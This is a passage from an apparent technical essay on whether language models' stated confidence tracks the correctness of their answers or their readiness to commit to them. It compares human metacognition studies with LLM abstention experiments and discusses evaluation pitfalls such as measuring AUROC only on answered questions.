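But the decisions stayed flat too. If the penalty did not change the models' readiness to answer, a rating that expressed this readiness would not have changed either. Both views predict this result, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

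GPT-5 nano committed to nearly all of its GPQA answers while reporting an average confidence of 0.68. This rules out a simple version of the readiness view, in which the stated number is the model's chance of committing. The ratings could still express relative readiness, with higher numbers for the answers the model would be last to give up.

Zong and colleagues' payoffs are more informative because they did change decisions. Adding them to the prompt reduced GPT-5 mini's calibration error over all questions, including its guesses after abstaining, from 0.17 to 0.10. The published rates imply that the share of wrong answers hardly changed, from about 54% to 55%. So the confidence ratings themselves probably changed, which we would not expect if they reflected only how likely the model thought it was to be right.

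This is weak evidence for a readiness to commit, however, because the model gave its rating after its decision and in the same reply. The rating may have been low only to match the "I don't know" before it. Kumaran and colleagues found that token-probability confidence also changes when it is measured alongside the decision. Confidence measured before GPT-4o was given a cut-off had a correlation of −0.69 with its abstentions, and the cut-off had a correlation of 0.63. When they measured confidence after giving the cut-off, its correlation was −0.91 and the cut-off's fell to 0.11, so the later measure already reflected most of the cut-off's effect. Part of this change is arithmetic, since the abstain option takes probability away from the real answers.

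A better test would vary the reward for abstaining, which affects the model's decisions, instead of the penalty for mistakes, which mostly does not. The researcher would show the model an answer it had already given, state the reward, and ask for its confidence in a separate step before asking whether to give or withhold the answer. If a higher reward led the model to withhold more answers but left its confidence ratings unchanged, the ratings would not depend on the part of its willingness to answer that responds to incentives. If the ratings also fell, they could not be judgements of correctness alone.

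## Why stated confidence might follow commitment

In experiments published in 1996, people's confidence was also a better predictor of which answers they would volunteer than of which were right. The difference was very large on misleading questions, where false beliefs were enough to produce it. Researchers have suggested several reasons why a language model's stated confidence might also follow commitment, but they have tested only some of them on the decision to abstain.

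### The same pattern in people

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (1996), Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students a 60-question general-knowledge test. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test for money and could leave questions blank. As in Kumaran's experiments, each answer had a confidence rating, a mark of right or wrong, and a later decision to give or withhold it.

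The researchers measured both relationships with gamma, which compares the same pairs of answers as AUROC but leaves out ties. Gamma is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column below gives the AUROC without ties, which is $(1+\gamma)/2$.

| Questions | Gamma for correctness | Gamma for volunteering | Gap in AUROC |
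|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, open answers | 0.87 | 0.97 | +0.05 |
| Experiment 1, five options | 0.68 | 0.93 | +0.13 |
| Experiment 2, standard | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| Experiment 2, misleading | 0.26 | 0.88 | +0.31 |

Kumaran writes that studies of human confidence "typically do not test" whether it predicts a later decision better than it predicts correctness on the same trials. Koriat and Goldsmith made this comparison with students in their first experiment, and the difference was statistically significant for both kinds of question. The students' gap with five options was +0.13, the same as the median gap for the ten-label ratings in Kumaran's eight model–dataset pairs without written-out reasoning, although the match is rough because Kumaran's AUROCs count ties. The students' confidence predicted both the decision and correctness much better than the models' did.

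The second experiment, with 30 students, mixed standard questions with misleading ones. For example, many people confidently answer Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. The students' average confidence was almost the same on the two sets (31% and 32%), but they got 28% of the standard questions right and only 12% of the misleading ones. They also used similar cut-offs for volunteering an answer, estimated at 0.68 and 0.63. The gap grew because their confidence on the misleading questions had little relation to whether they were right, but they still used it in much the same way to decide whether to answer.

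Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no reason to withhold the answer. So in people, a gap more than twice Kumaran's median can arise without any extra readiness to commit.

In the first experiment, students who wrote their own answers and students who chose among five options were about equally well calibrated, but the first group's confidence predicted correctness much better. Koriat and Goldsmith attribute this to the wider spread of the first group's confidence, with 58% of its ratings in the two most extreme categories compared with 46% for the second group. Kumaran's tests without written-out reasoning all used multiple-choice questions, so part of the models' gap may come from the format.

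Students responded to stakes much more than the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from one to ten times the reward for a right one, the students' estimated confidence cut-off for answering rose from 0.61 to 0.84, while the best cut-off rose from 0.50 to 0.91. A confidence cut-off also accounted for 92% of the students' decisions, so they came closer than the models to following a strict cut-off. Under that rule, confidence predicts abstention better than correctness even when the confidence is accurate.

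### A second look at the answer

Kumaran suggests that token-probability confidence resembles first-order confidence and that verbal confidence resembles second-order confidence, which comes from a separate evaluation of the choice. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, gave these ideas a mathematical form. In their model, a person decides whether a stimulus is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). A noisy internal reading, $X_{\text{act}}$, determines the choice $a$, which is "right" if the reading is above zero. Another reading, $X_{\text{conf}}$, informs the person's confidence, defined as the probability that the choice matches the truth:

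$$z = P(a=d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a).$$

In a first-order model, the two readings are identical. A person who chose "right" has evidence favoring "right", so their confidence can't fall below one half and they can't notice a mistake. A postdecisional model adds evidence that arrives after the choice, which can change the person's mind. In a second-order model, the readings are correlated, but each has its own noise. The person has to infer how likely their choice was to be correct, much as they would judge someone else's choice.

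Two findings count against the first-order view that a language model's stated confidence simply repeats its token probabilities. In their SimpleQA study, Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models even when token-probability confidence was also a predictor. The second finding comes from an error-detection experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence, then saw each answer again and judged whether that answer was correct.

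Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities alone predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal confidence raised it to 0.83. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted the verdict no better than chance (0.48), while verbal confidence reached 0.74. Something other than token probabilities therefore affected both the rating and the verdict. This could be a second-order evaluation, but Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model also accounts for error detection in people.

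In this experiment, the model was asked to judge whether the answer was right, not whether to show it to a user. Its verbal confidence still predicted that judgement much better than token probabilities did, but was slightly worse at predicting whether the answer was actually right (0.74 against 0.76). Kumaran found a similar contrast with abstention. A flawed judgement of correctness could produce both results, but a readiness to commit could do so only if it influences the model even when the prompt is only about correctness.

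A model's stated confidence might follow its commitment to an answer. Gemma was less likely to answer "correct" when it judged answers it had not given. But it had passed over those answers when it chose its own, so it probably would have judged them less plausible anyway. The experiment can't separate the effect of having given an answer from the effect of judging it more plausible.

The evaluation also seems to draw on some knowledge of the right answer. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, its internal state just after the original answer predicted whether the replacement would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61. Its stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict together predicted this no better than chance. The effect is small, but it would not be expected if the signal reflected only Gemma's readiness to stand by its first answer.

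Confidence in Fleming and Daw's model is always an estimate of the chance of being right, so the model has no term for readiness to commit. It can still explain the gap if $X_{\text{conf}}$ is noisier than $X_{\text{act}}$ and also guides the decision to commit. This is the shared-noise alternative to Kumaran's added component. Second-order theory therefore supports the idea of a separate evaluation, but gives no particular support to the idea that this evaluation measures commitment.

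Second-order confidence does make one distinctive prediction, that making a choice should change a person's confidence, because the choice is evidence about what they perceived. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the simulated person's confidence was about 0.7 even when $X_{\text{conf}}$ favoured neither direction, because their choices were usually right. An anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw reanalysed fits this account, since people's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better when given after the choice than before it.

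An experimenter could compare a language model's confidence in an option before and after the model chooses it. If choosing made the ratings better at predicting abstention but no better at predicting correctness, the result would count against Fleming and Daw's account, in which the choice provides useful evidence. It would support the idea that confidence reflects a readiness to commit.

### Answers the model gives consistently

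Many people would answer "Sydney" every time they were asked for the capital of Australia, even though it is wrong. A language model can be sure of a wrong answer in the same way, and its confidence may reflect how settled the answer is rather than whether it is true.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports the most direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' verbal confidence correlated at only 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read this confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking for it in words.

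They compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on a few options:

$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of their probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its output consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. The probability it gives to the correct option is 0.97 if its favourite is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

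On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, so it was far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the training and test questions were much more alike, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on science or medical questions. The models seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, and to have relied on the consistency of their answers elsewhere.

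If a model also commits to the answers it gives most consistently, confidence that follows consistency will predict commitment better than it predicts correctness. But the study did not measure abstention, and its definition of consistency fits Kumaran's results badly. That definition uses the same option probabilities as token-probability confidence, so a rating that measured consistency would mostly restate that confidence. Kumaran's verbal labels did not. If this kind of consistency were the cause, token-probability confidence should also have predicted abstention better than correctness, but it mostly did not.

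A broader kind of consistency might still explain the gap. The researchers cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they see is more closely related to their chance of giving the same answer again than to their accuracy. The researchers suggest that commitment in Kumaran's task may be comparable. To test this, an experimenter could reword each question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If that consistency explained the part of verbal confidence that predicts abstention beyond what token probabilities predict, it would be a good explanation for the gap. Kumaran's difficulty control doesn't settle this, because it is based on how often GPT-4o was right, and a model can be consistently wrong.

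### What token probabilities measure

In Kumaran's argument for an added component, token-probability confidence stands in for the evidence that an answer is correct. But a model might give an option a high probability for reasons largely unrelated to evidence, such as a bias toward one response word. If token probabilities mainly reflected such biases, subtracting the probabilities would leave much of the evidence in the residual.

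In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues tested this with simple two-choice tasks, such as deciding which of two image patches has the higher contrast. An ideal observer's internal evidence in such a task is

$$x = \Delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The sign of $x$ determines the choice, and a larger $|x|$ means a higher chance that the choice is right. The researchers asked whether the difference between the two answers' logits behaves like $x$.

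The most demanding check is whether confidence in wrong answers falls as the task gets easier, while confidence in right answers rises. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When $\Delta$ is 0.5, the average $|x|$ is 1.01 on right answers and 0.64 on wrong ones. When $\Delta$ is 2, the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. Confidence in wrong answers should fall because noise that outweighs a large true difference usually does so only narrowly.

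Four models, including Gemini Flash 3, showed this pattern in nearly all the tasks they were given. Among images of equal difficulty, accuracy was also higher when the logit difference was larger. The pattern appeared again when two of the models compared the populations of pairs of cities, a task closer to the factual questions in Kumaran's abstention experiments. In these settings, token probabilities do seem to reflect evidence, which supports using them as a stand-in for it.

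Confidence scores can also reflect a preference for one answer. When two circles were the same size, Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose the lower one as larger only about 12.5% of the time, although its logit difference still followed the true difference in size. A constant preference like this inflates confidence whenever the model gives the preferred answer, and the researchers' checks don't rule this out.

The result was also less clear for blurred pictures of scenes with many objects. Logit differences still predicted correctness, but for wrong answers they didn't decrease as the pictures got sharper. The researchers argue that this isn't evidence against their account, because nobody knows what an ideal observer would do in such a task. That is reasonable, but it also means we can't yet learn much from the test about the complex questions people usually ask language models.

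In the study's one test of abstention, Qwen2.5-VL was shown its earlier answers to the contrast task and told to abstain if an answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them, even though 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. Of the answers it committed to, 99.95% were right. The researchers call this near-optimal, which is fair for how the model ranked its answers, but its cut-off was too strict.

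The logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for correctness in the main contrast task. If the two sets of trials are comparable, its AUROC was about 0.07 lower for abstention. This agrees with Kumaran's finding that token-probability confidence has no general advantage in predicting decisions. But the researchers did not compare the logit difference with verbal confidence here. They suggest that verbal confidence may reflect "broader uncertainty about the answer", which is a milder interpretation than Kumaran's view that it reflects readiness to commit.

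### What training rewards

Kumaran suggests that training might be the cause, but notes that the experiments don't identify one. Developers train models to follow instructions and produce responses that people or automated graders prefer. This may reward a model for sounding suitably cautious or assured, and for abstaining when that seems appropriate, even if its confidence doesn't match whether its answers are correct. The idea is plausible because a grader can often judge the tone of a reply more easily than the truth of an obscure fact.

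The experiment on learned confidence makes this conjecture less necessary. The researchers trained models directly on their own accuracy, with no reward for tone, and their confidence still followed consistency on unfamiliar topics. Confidence can therefore be weakly related to truth even when training aims at truth. But this doesn't refute the conjecture, since those models never had to state their confidence in words after training or decide whether to abstain.

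A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, changing only how the developer rewards stated confidence. The developer would reward the first copy more when its confidence matched whether it was right, and the second more when graders liked its tone. If Kumaran's conjecture is correct, verbal confidence should help predict the second copy's abstentions beyond what its token probabilities explain, and should help more than it does for the first copy. Measuring only how much better confidence predicts abstention than correctness would not be enough, because training a model to apply its confidence more strictly would also widen that gap.

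An easier test would compare a model before and after instruction training. If the extra link between verbal confidence and abstention was just as strong before training, the training could not be its source. But models without instruction training often follow rating prompts poorly, so a weak link before training would be hard to interpret.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together. The model could form its confidence by taking a second look at its answer and using consistency as one cue, and training could determine how much weight that cue gets. The doubt about token probabilities is different because it would weaken Kumaran's evidence for an added component instead of explaining where that component comes from.

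| Explanation | Did the main experiments measure verbal confidence? | Did they measure abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate evaluation after the choice | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency of the answer | Only before training | No |
| Token probabilities as a preference score | No | Yes, in one model |
| Rewards for tone during training | No direct test | No direct test |

A separate evaluation of the answer is the best-supported explanation, but the abstention experiments don't show whether that evaluation is a poor judgement of correctness or includes a readiness to commit. Koriat and Goldsmith's misleading questions could help narrow this down. If a model firmly holds a false belief, its token probabilities and verbal confidence should both be high, and both should exceed its accuracy by more on misleading questions than on standard ones. If only verbal confidence showed this larger gap, the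 problem would probably be in how the model reviews its answer rather than in the belief that led it to choose that answer.

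## What goes wrong when one prediction is taken for the other

Even if a model's confidence predicts its abstentions well, those abstentions may not remove many wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B's confidence labels predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.80, but abstaining raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kumaran reports how often each model abstained on its right and wrong answers. Gemma 4 answered 57.8% of the questions correctly, and abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly, and abstained on 65.1% of its right answers and 84.6% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, these rates give:

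| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 497 | 222 |
| Wrong answers given | 351 | 56 |
| Right answers withheld | 81 | 415 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 71 | 307 |
| Coverage | 85% | 28% |
| Accuracy when answering | 58.6% | 79.9% |

When Gemma 4 answered, it was right 497 times out of 848, or 58.6%. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy would have been about 57.8%. GPT-4o's abstentions raised its accuracy by 16 points.

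The abstention AUROC is a poor guide to how much a user gains. For the confidence labels, it was 0.80 for Gemma 4 and 0.71 for GPT-4o, which puts the models in the wrong order. The labels' correctness AUROCs were low for both models, at 0.53 and 0.59. With ratings from 0 to 100, the abstention AUROCs were 0.61 for Gemma 4 and 0.84 for GPT-4o, which happens to be the right order.

To reach its higher accuracy, GPT-4o withheld more right answers (415) than wrong ones (307). If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, abstaining lowered its score from 274 to 166. Abstaining helps GPT-4o only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.35 points. At a penalty of 3, GPT-4o would score about 54 and Gemma 4 about −556.

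### Checking confidence against the model's own abstentions

A developer without answers marked right or wrong can still see which answers a model withholds, and might choose a confidence score by how well it predicts this. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, that would favour the labels, which predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for token probabilities. But token probabilities predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.53 for the labels.

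We can estimate how much accuracy this choice loses by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. If the developer showed users the half of Gemma 4's answers with the highest scores, about 60% of those answers would be right if the scores came from the labels, and 69% if they came from token probabilities.

Training on answers marked right or wrong avoids this problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained a separate selector on 8,000 marked answers from Qwen3-14B to predict which were correct. It compared the selector with a cut-off on the original model's probability that its answer was true, rescaled to match observed accuracy. On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. A lower cut-off on the original score would also have raised coverage,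 but normally with more errors.

The selector did less well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It beat the original score but earned less than always abstaining would have. Marked answers from one kind of question may therefore not be enough for another kind.

Marked answers can also be used to set the cut-off. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose a list of $K$ possible cut-offs in advance. For each one, they find the error rate $\hat R$ among the $n$ held-out answers that pass it, and add a margin for chance:

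$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

They then use the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping this total below the user's limit. The true error rate is also below the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided future questions resemble the held-out ones.

For example, suppose 1,000 held-out answers pass one of 20 cut-offs and 80 are wrong. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, and adding it to the 8% error rate gives 13.5%. The cut-off therefore meets a limit of 15% but not one of 10%. The method works with any confidence score, though a poor score mostly reduces coverage. If no cut-off meets the limit, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. However, the printed algorithm omits $K$ and tries every observed score as a cut-off, and the proof does not cover that version.

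### Treating abstention as proof that the model lacked the answer

On SimpleQA, 53% of the answers that Gemma 4 withheld were right, as were 57% of those that GPT-4o withheld. An "I don't know" therefore doesn't show that the model could not have given the right answer.

These figures don't prove that the models knew the answers either. One of the three wrong options was similar in meaning to the right one, and around 80% of both models' errors were on that option. A model that ruled out the other two wrong options and then guessed would be right half the time, which is close to the accuracy of Gemma 4's withheld answers.

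The effect of the prompt is better evidence that abstention depends on more than knowledge. GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its SimpleQA answers when the prompt warned it to be careful, and 34.6% when Kumaran removed the warning. The answers were the same in both cases, so GPT-4o must have withheld at least 37% of them only because of the warning.

Lucky guesses are rarer on PopQA, where models write their own answers. In tests by Zong and colleagues, when the prompt only told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, the model withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. With their full prompt, it withheld 19% of them.

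DeepSeek R1 is an extreme case, having withdrawn nearly all its answers in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed that study's 20 models on 452 two-option questions. R1 got 446 right and withdrew 422 of those answers. Guessing would not produce 446 right answers, so R1's withdrawals are very weak evidence of what it knew.

### Expecting a model to act on good confidence

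On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4's token-probability confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, the highest for any score in Kumaran's experiments without written-out reasoning. But Gemma 4 withheld only about 26 of its wrong answers (10.3%) and 6 of its right ones. Its accuracy was 49.4% on all 500 answers and 51.5% on those it didn't withhold.

Gemma 4 chose those 32 answers well, but it gave the user about 227 other wrong answers. By the same bell-curve estimate, if a developer showed only the half of the answers with the highest token-probability confidence, about 71% of them would be right. A developer can't predict from a good correctness AUROC what the model will do if left to decide whether to answer, as the experiments with rising penalties also showed.

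Models can also fail to use their confidence to set how long they reason. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rose with stated confidence, whether models stated it before or after solving the problem. But no model consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low. Anthropic's models wrote shorter reasoning when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote longer reasoning.

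Cacioli compared the 20 models' choices to keep or withdraw answers with the confidence they stated on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Three models did badly on the first test, or made too few errors for a verdict, but had fairly informative stated confidence:

| Model | Keep-or-withdraw choices | Correctness AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Withdrew 422 of 446 right answers | 0.77 |
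| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 23 of 24 wrong answers | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kept 26 of 27 wrong answers | 0.75 |

Three Gemma 3 models showed the reverse. They withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but their stated confidence on MMLU separated right answers from wrong ones little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58). Across all 20 models, how well a model's choices to withdraw answers tracked correctness was almost uncorrelated with how well its stated confidence did (−0.07). The two tests used different questions, so some of the mismatch may come from the subject matter.

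### Measuring correctness only on answered questions

In ordinary use, a developer may be able to grade only the answers the model gave. This leaves out most of the low-confidence answers, which can make a good confidence score look useless.

Suppose a model gives eight answers. The four right ones have confidence 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the four wrong ones have 0.75, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the correctness AUROC is 0.88.

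If the model now abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, it withholds three wrong answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 50% to 80%. The only wrong answer left is the one at 0.75, which ranks below two of the right answers and above the other two, so the AUROC on the answered questions is 0.50, no better than chance. The AUROC is this low because the model, by abstaining, has already removed most of the errors it could detect from its confidence.

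The same thing happens with a perfectly calibrated score. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model abstains below 0.5, the scores on the questions it answers run from 0.5 to 1, and the correctness AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.72. A model that answered everything with an equally good score would still have an AUROC of 0.83, so its score would wrongly look better.

This mistake also inflates the decision–truth gap. The abstention AUROC compares given answers with withheld ones, so it has to include every question. In the eight-answer example, the abstention AUROC is 1, and the gap rises from 0.13 when correctness is measured on all eight answers to 0.50 when it is measured only on the five answered questions.

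Selection also affects calibration, in a direction that varies by model. With Zong and colleagues' full prompt, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.15 on the questions it answered and 0.10 on all questions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 0.31 and 0.33.

Getting an answer to every question avoids these distortions. If that is too expensive in a working product, a developer could grade a random sample of the withheld answers and weight the sampled answers to represent the rest.

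### Declined questions recorded as confident errors

Researchers can also distort results by including withheld answers incorrectly. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) first reported in April that DeepSeek R1's confidence was badly inverted. Its accuracy was 85.3% across all 524 questions but 11.3% among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, so anyone who chose to show only those answers would have shown mostly errors.

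Cacioli withdrew the result in November. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the test's 72 free-text questions. The software recorded each refusal with its default values, as if R1 had kept its answer and bet that it was right. The grading then marked the missing answers as wrong. These 71 records made up 13.5% of the data, enough to fill the top 10% by confidence. Without the free-text questions, R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every level of coverage.

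The correction also changes a finding from a companion study. *Before You Interpret the Profile* described R1 as the only model that withdrew, on more than 0.6% of questions, an answer it had bet was right. Gemma 3 1B did this on 17% of its right answers and GPT-5.4 nano on 3%.

Both papers were meant to screen confidence signals before anyone calculates more elaborate statistics from them. The screen measures the share of wrong answers a model keeps and the share of right answers it withdraws. In the corrected version, a model passes only if it withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. Fifteen of the 20 models passed, R1 failed, and the evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

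The April paper claimed that the screen predicts how well confidence would work for selective answering. Cacioli now calls the test of that claim close to circular, because it used the same questions and the same keep-or-withdraw choices as the screen. The corrected results are useful for describing these models, but Cacioli settled several of the rules after seeing the data and has not yet tested them on new data.

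A screen like this needs at least 35 wrong answers from a model to show that it keeps nearly all of them, and up to 139 if the share it keeps is only just high enough to fail. Half of the models made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

For stated confidence, whether a model passes also depends on the cut-off. On MMLU, 24 of 33 models failed at a cut-off of 50 out of 100 because they rarely gave a rating that low. At cut-offs from 90 to 95, 28 or 29 passed. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95 even though its correctness AUROC was 0.505, close to chance, so passing doesn't mean the confidence is very useful.

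### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Wu and colleagues proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which measures how well a user would do by relying on stated confidence. The user answers when the confidence $s$ is at least a threshold $t$ and abstains otherwise. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, the penalty for which $t$ is the best cut-off. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives each answer a score of

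$$s \ \text{ if it is right}, \qquad s+\ln(1-s) \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

The cost of a wrong answer rises steeply as confidence approaches 1:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | −5.91 |

BAS can differ widely between models that score similarly on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had calibration errors of 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked their answers about equally well. Their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

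The difference depends heavily on a few extreme ratings. BAS would give an infinite penalty to a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1, so anyone using it has to cap confidence below 1. Raising that cap from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 points to the penalty for each wrong answer at the cap.

When Wu and colleagues rescaled Llama's confidence using answers marked right or wrong, its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. A model that always reported zero confidence would score 0, so most of the gain came from no longer trusting Llama's answers rather than from identifying the correct ones.

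BAS applies the user's rule to the model's stated confidence. Despite its name, it doesn't measure which answers the model itself would withhold, so a model could have a high BAS and still answer every question when left to decide. BAS is suitable for a product that applies its own cut-off, but a product that lets the model decide when to abstain also needs a test of those decisions.

### What a sound evaluation reports

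An evaluation should first ask the model to answer every question, and also record its confidence and whether it chooses to answer or abstain. It should separately count the questions the model declines even when asked for an answer, since there is no answer to mark. It should use the same confidence and abstention prompts that the product will use.

An evaluator can use these records to calculate the correctness AUROC and the abstention AUROC on the same answers. The evaluator should also report how often the model abstains on right answers and on wrong ones. Together with overall accuracy, these rates give coverage and accuracy on the questions the model answers, as in the calculation for Gemma 4 and GPT-4o. Kumaran found that models abstained more often on wrong answers in every model–dataset pair, but the difference ranged from 3 to 26 percentage points.

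Accuracy should be plotted against coverage for each confidence score, with the model's own decisions marked as a point on the same graph. A point below a score's curve means that a cut-off on that score would give more accurate answers at the same coverage. Kumaran's published figures don't include these curves for SimpleQA, but the bell-curve assumption gives a rough idea of the comparison:

| Model and coverage | All answers | Cut-off on confidence labels (estimate) | Model's own decisions | Cut-off on token probabilities (estimate) |
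|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, 85% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 58.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, 28% | 63.7% | 72% | 79.9% | 86% |

GPT-4o was better at choosing which answers to give than a cut-off on its labels would have been, so its decisions probably drew on evidence that the labels didn't reflect. A cut-off on token probabilities would probably have done even better for both models. Measuring the size of these differences would require the marked answers, because the labels have many ties and real scores don't follow exact bell curves.
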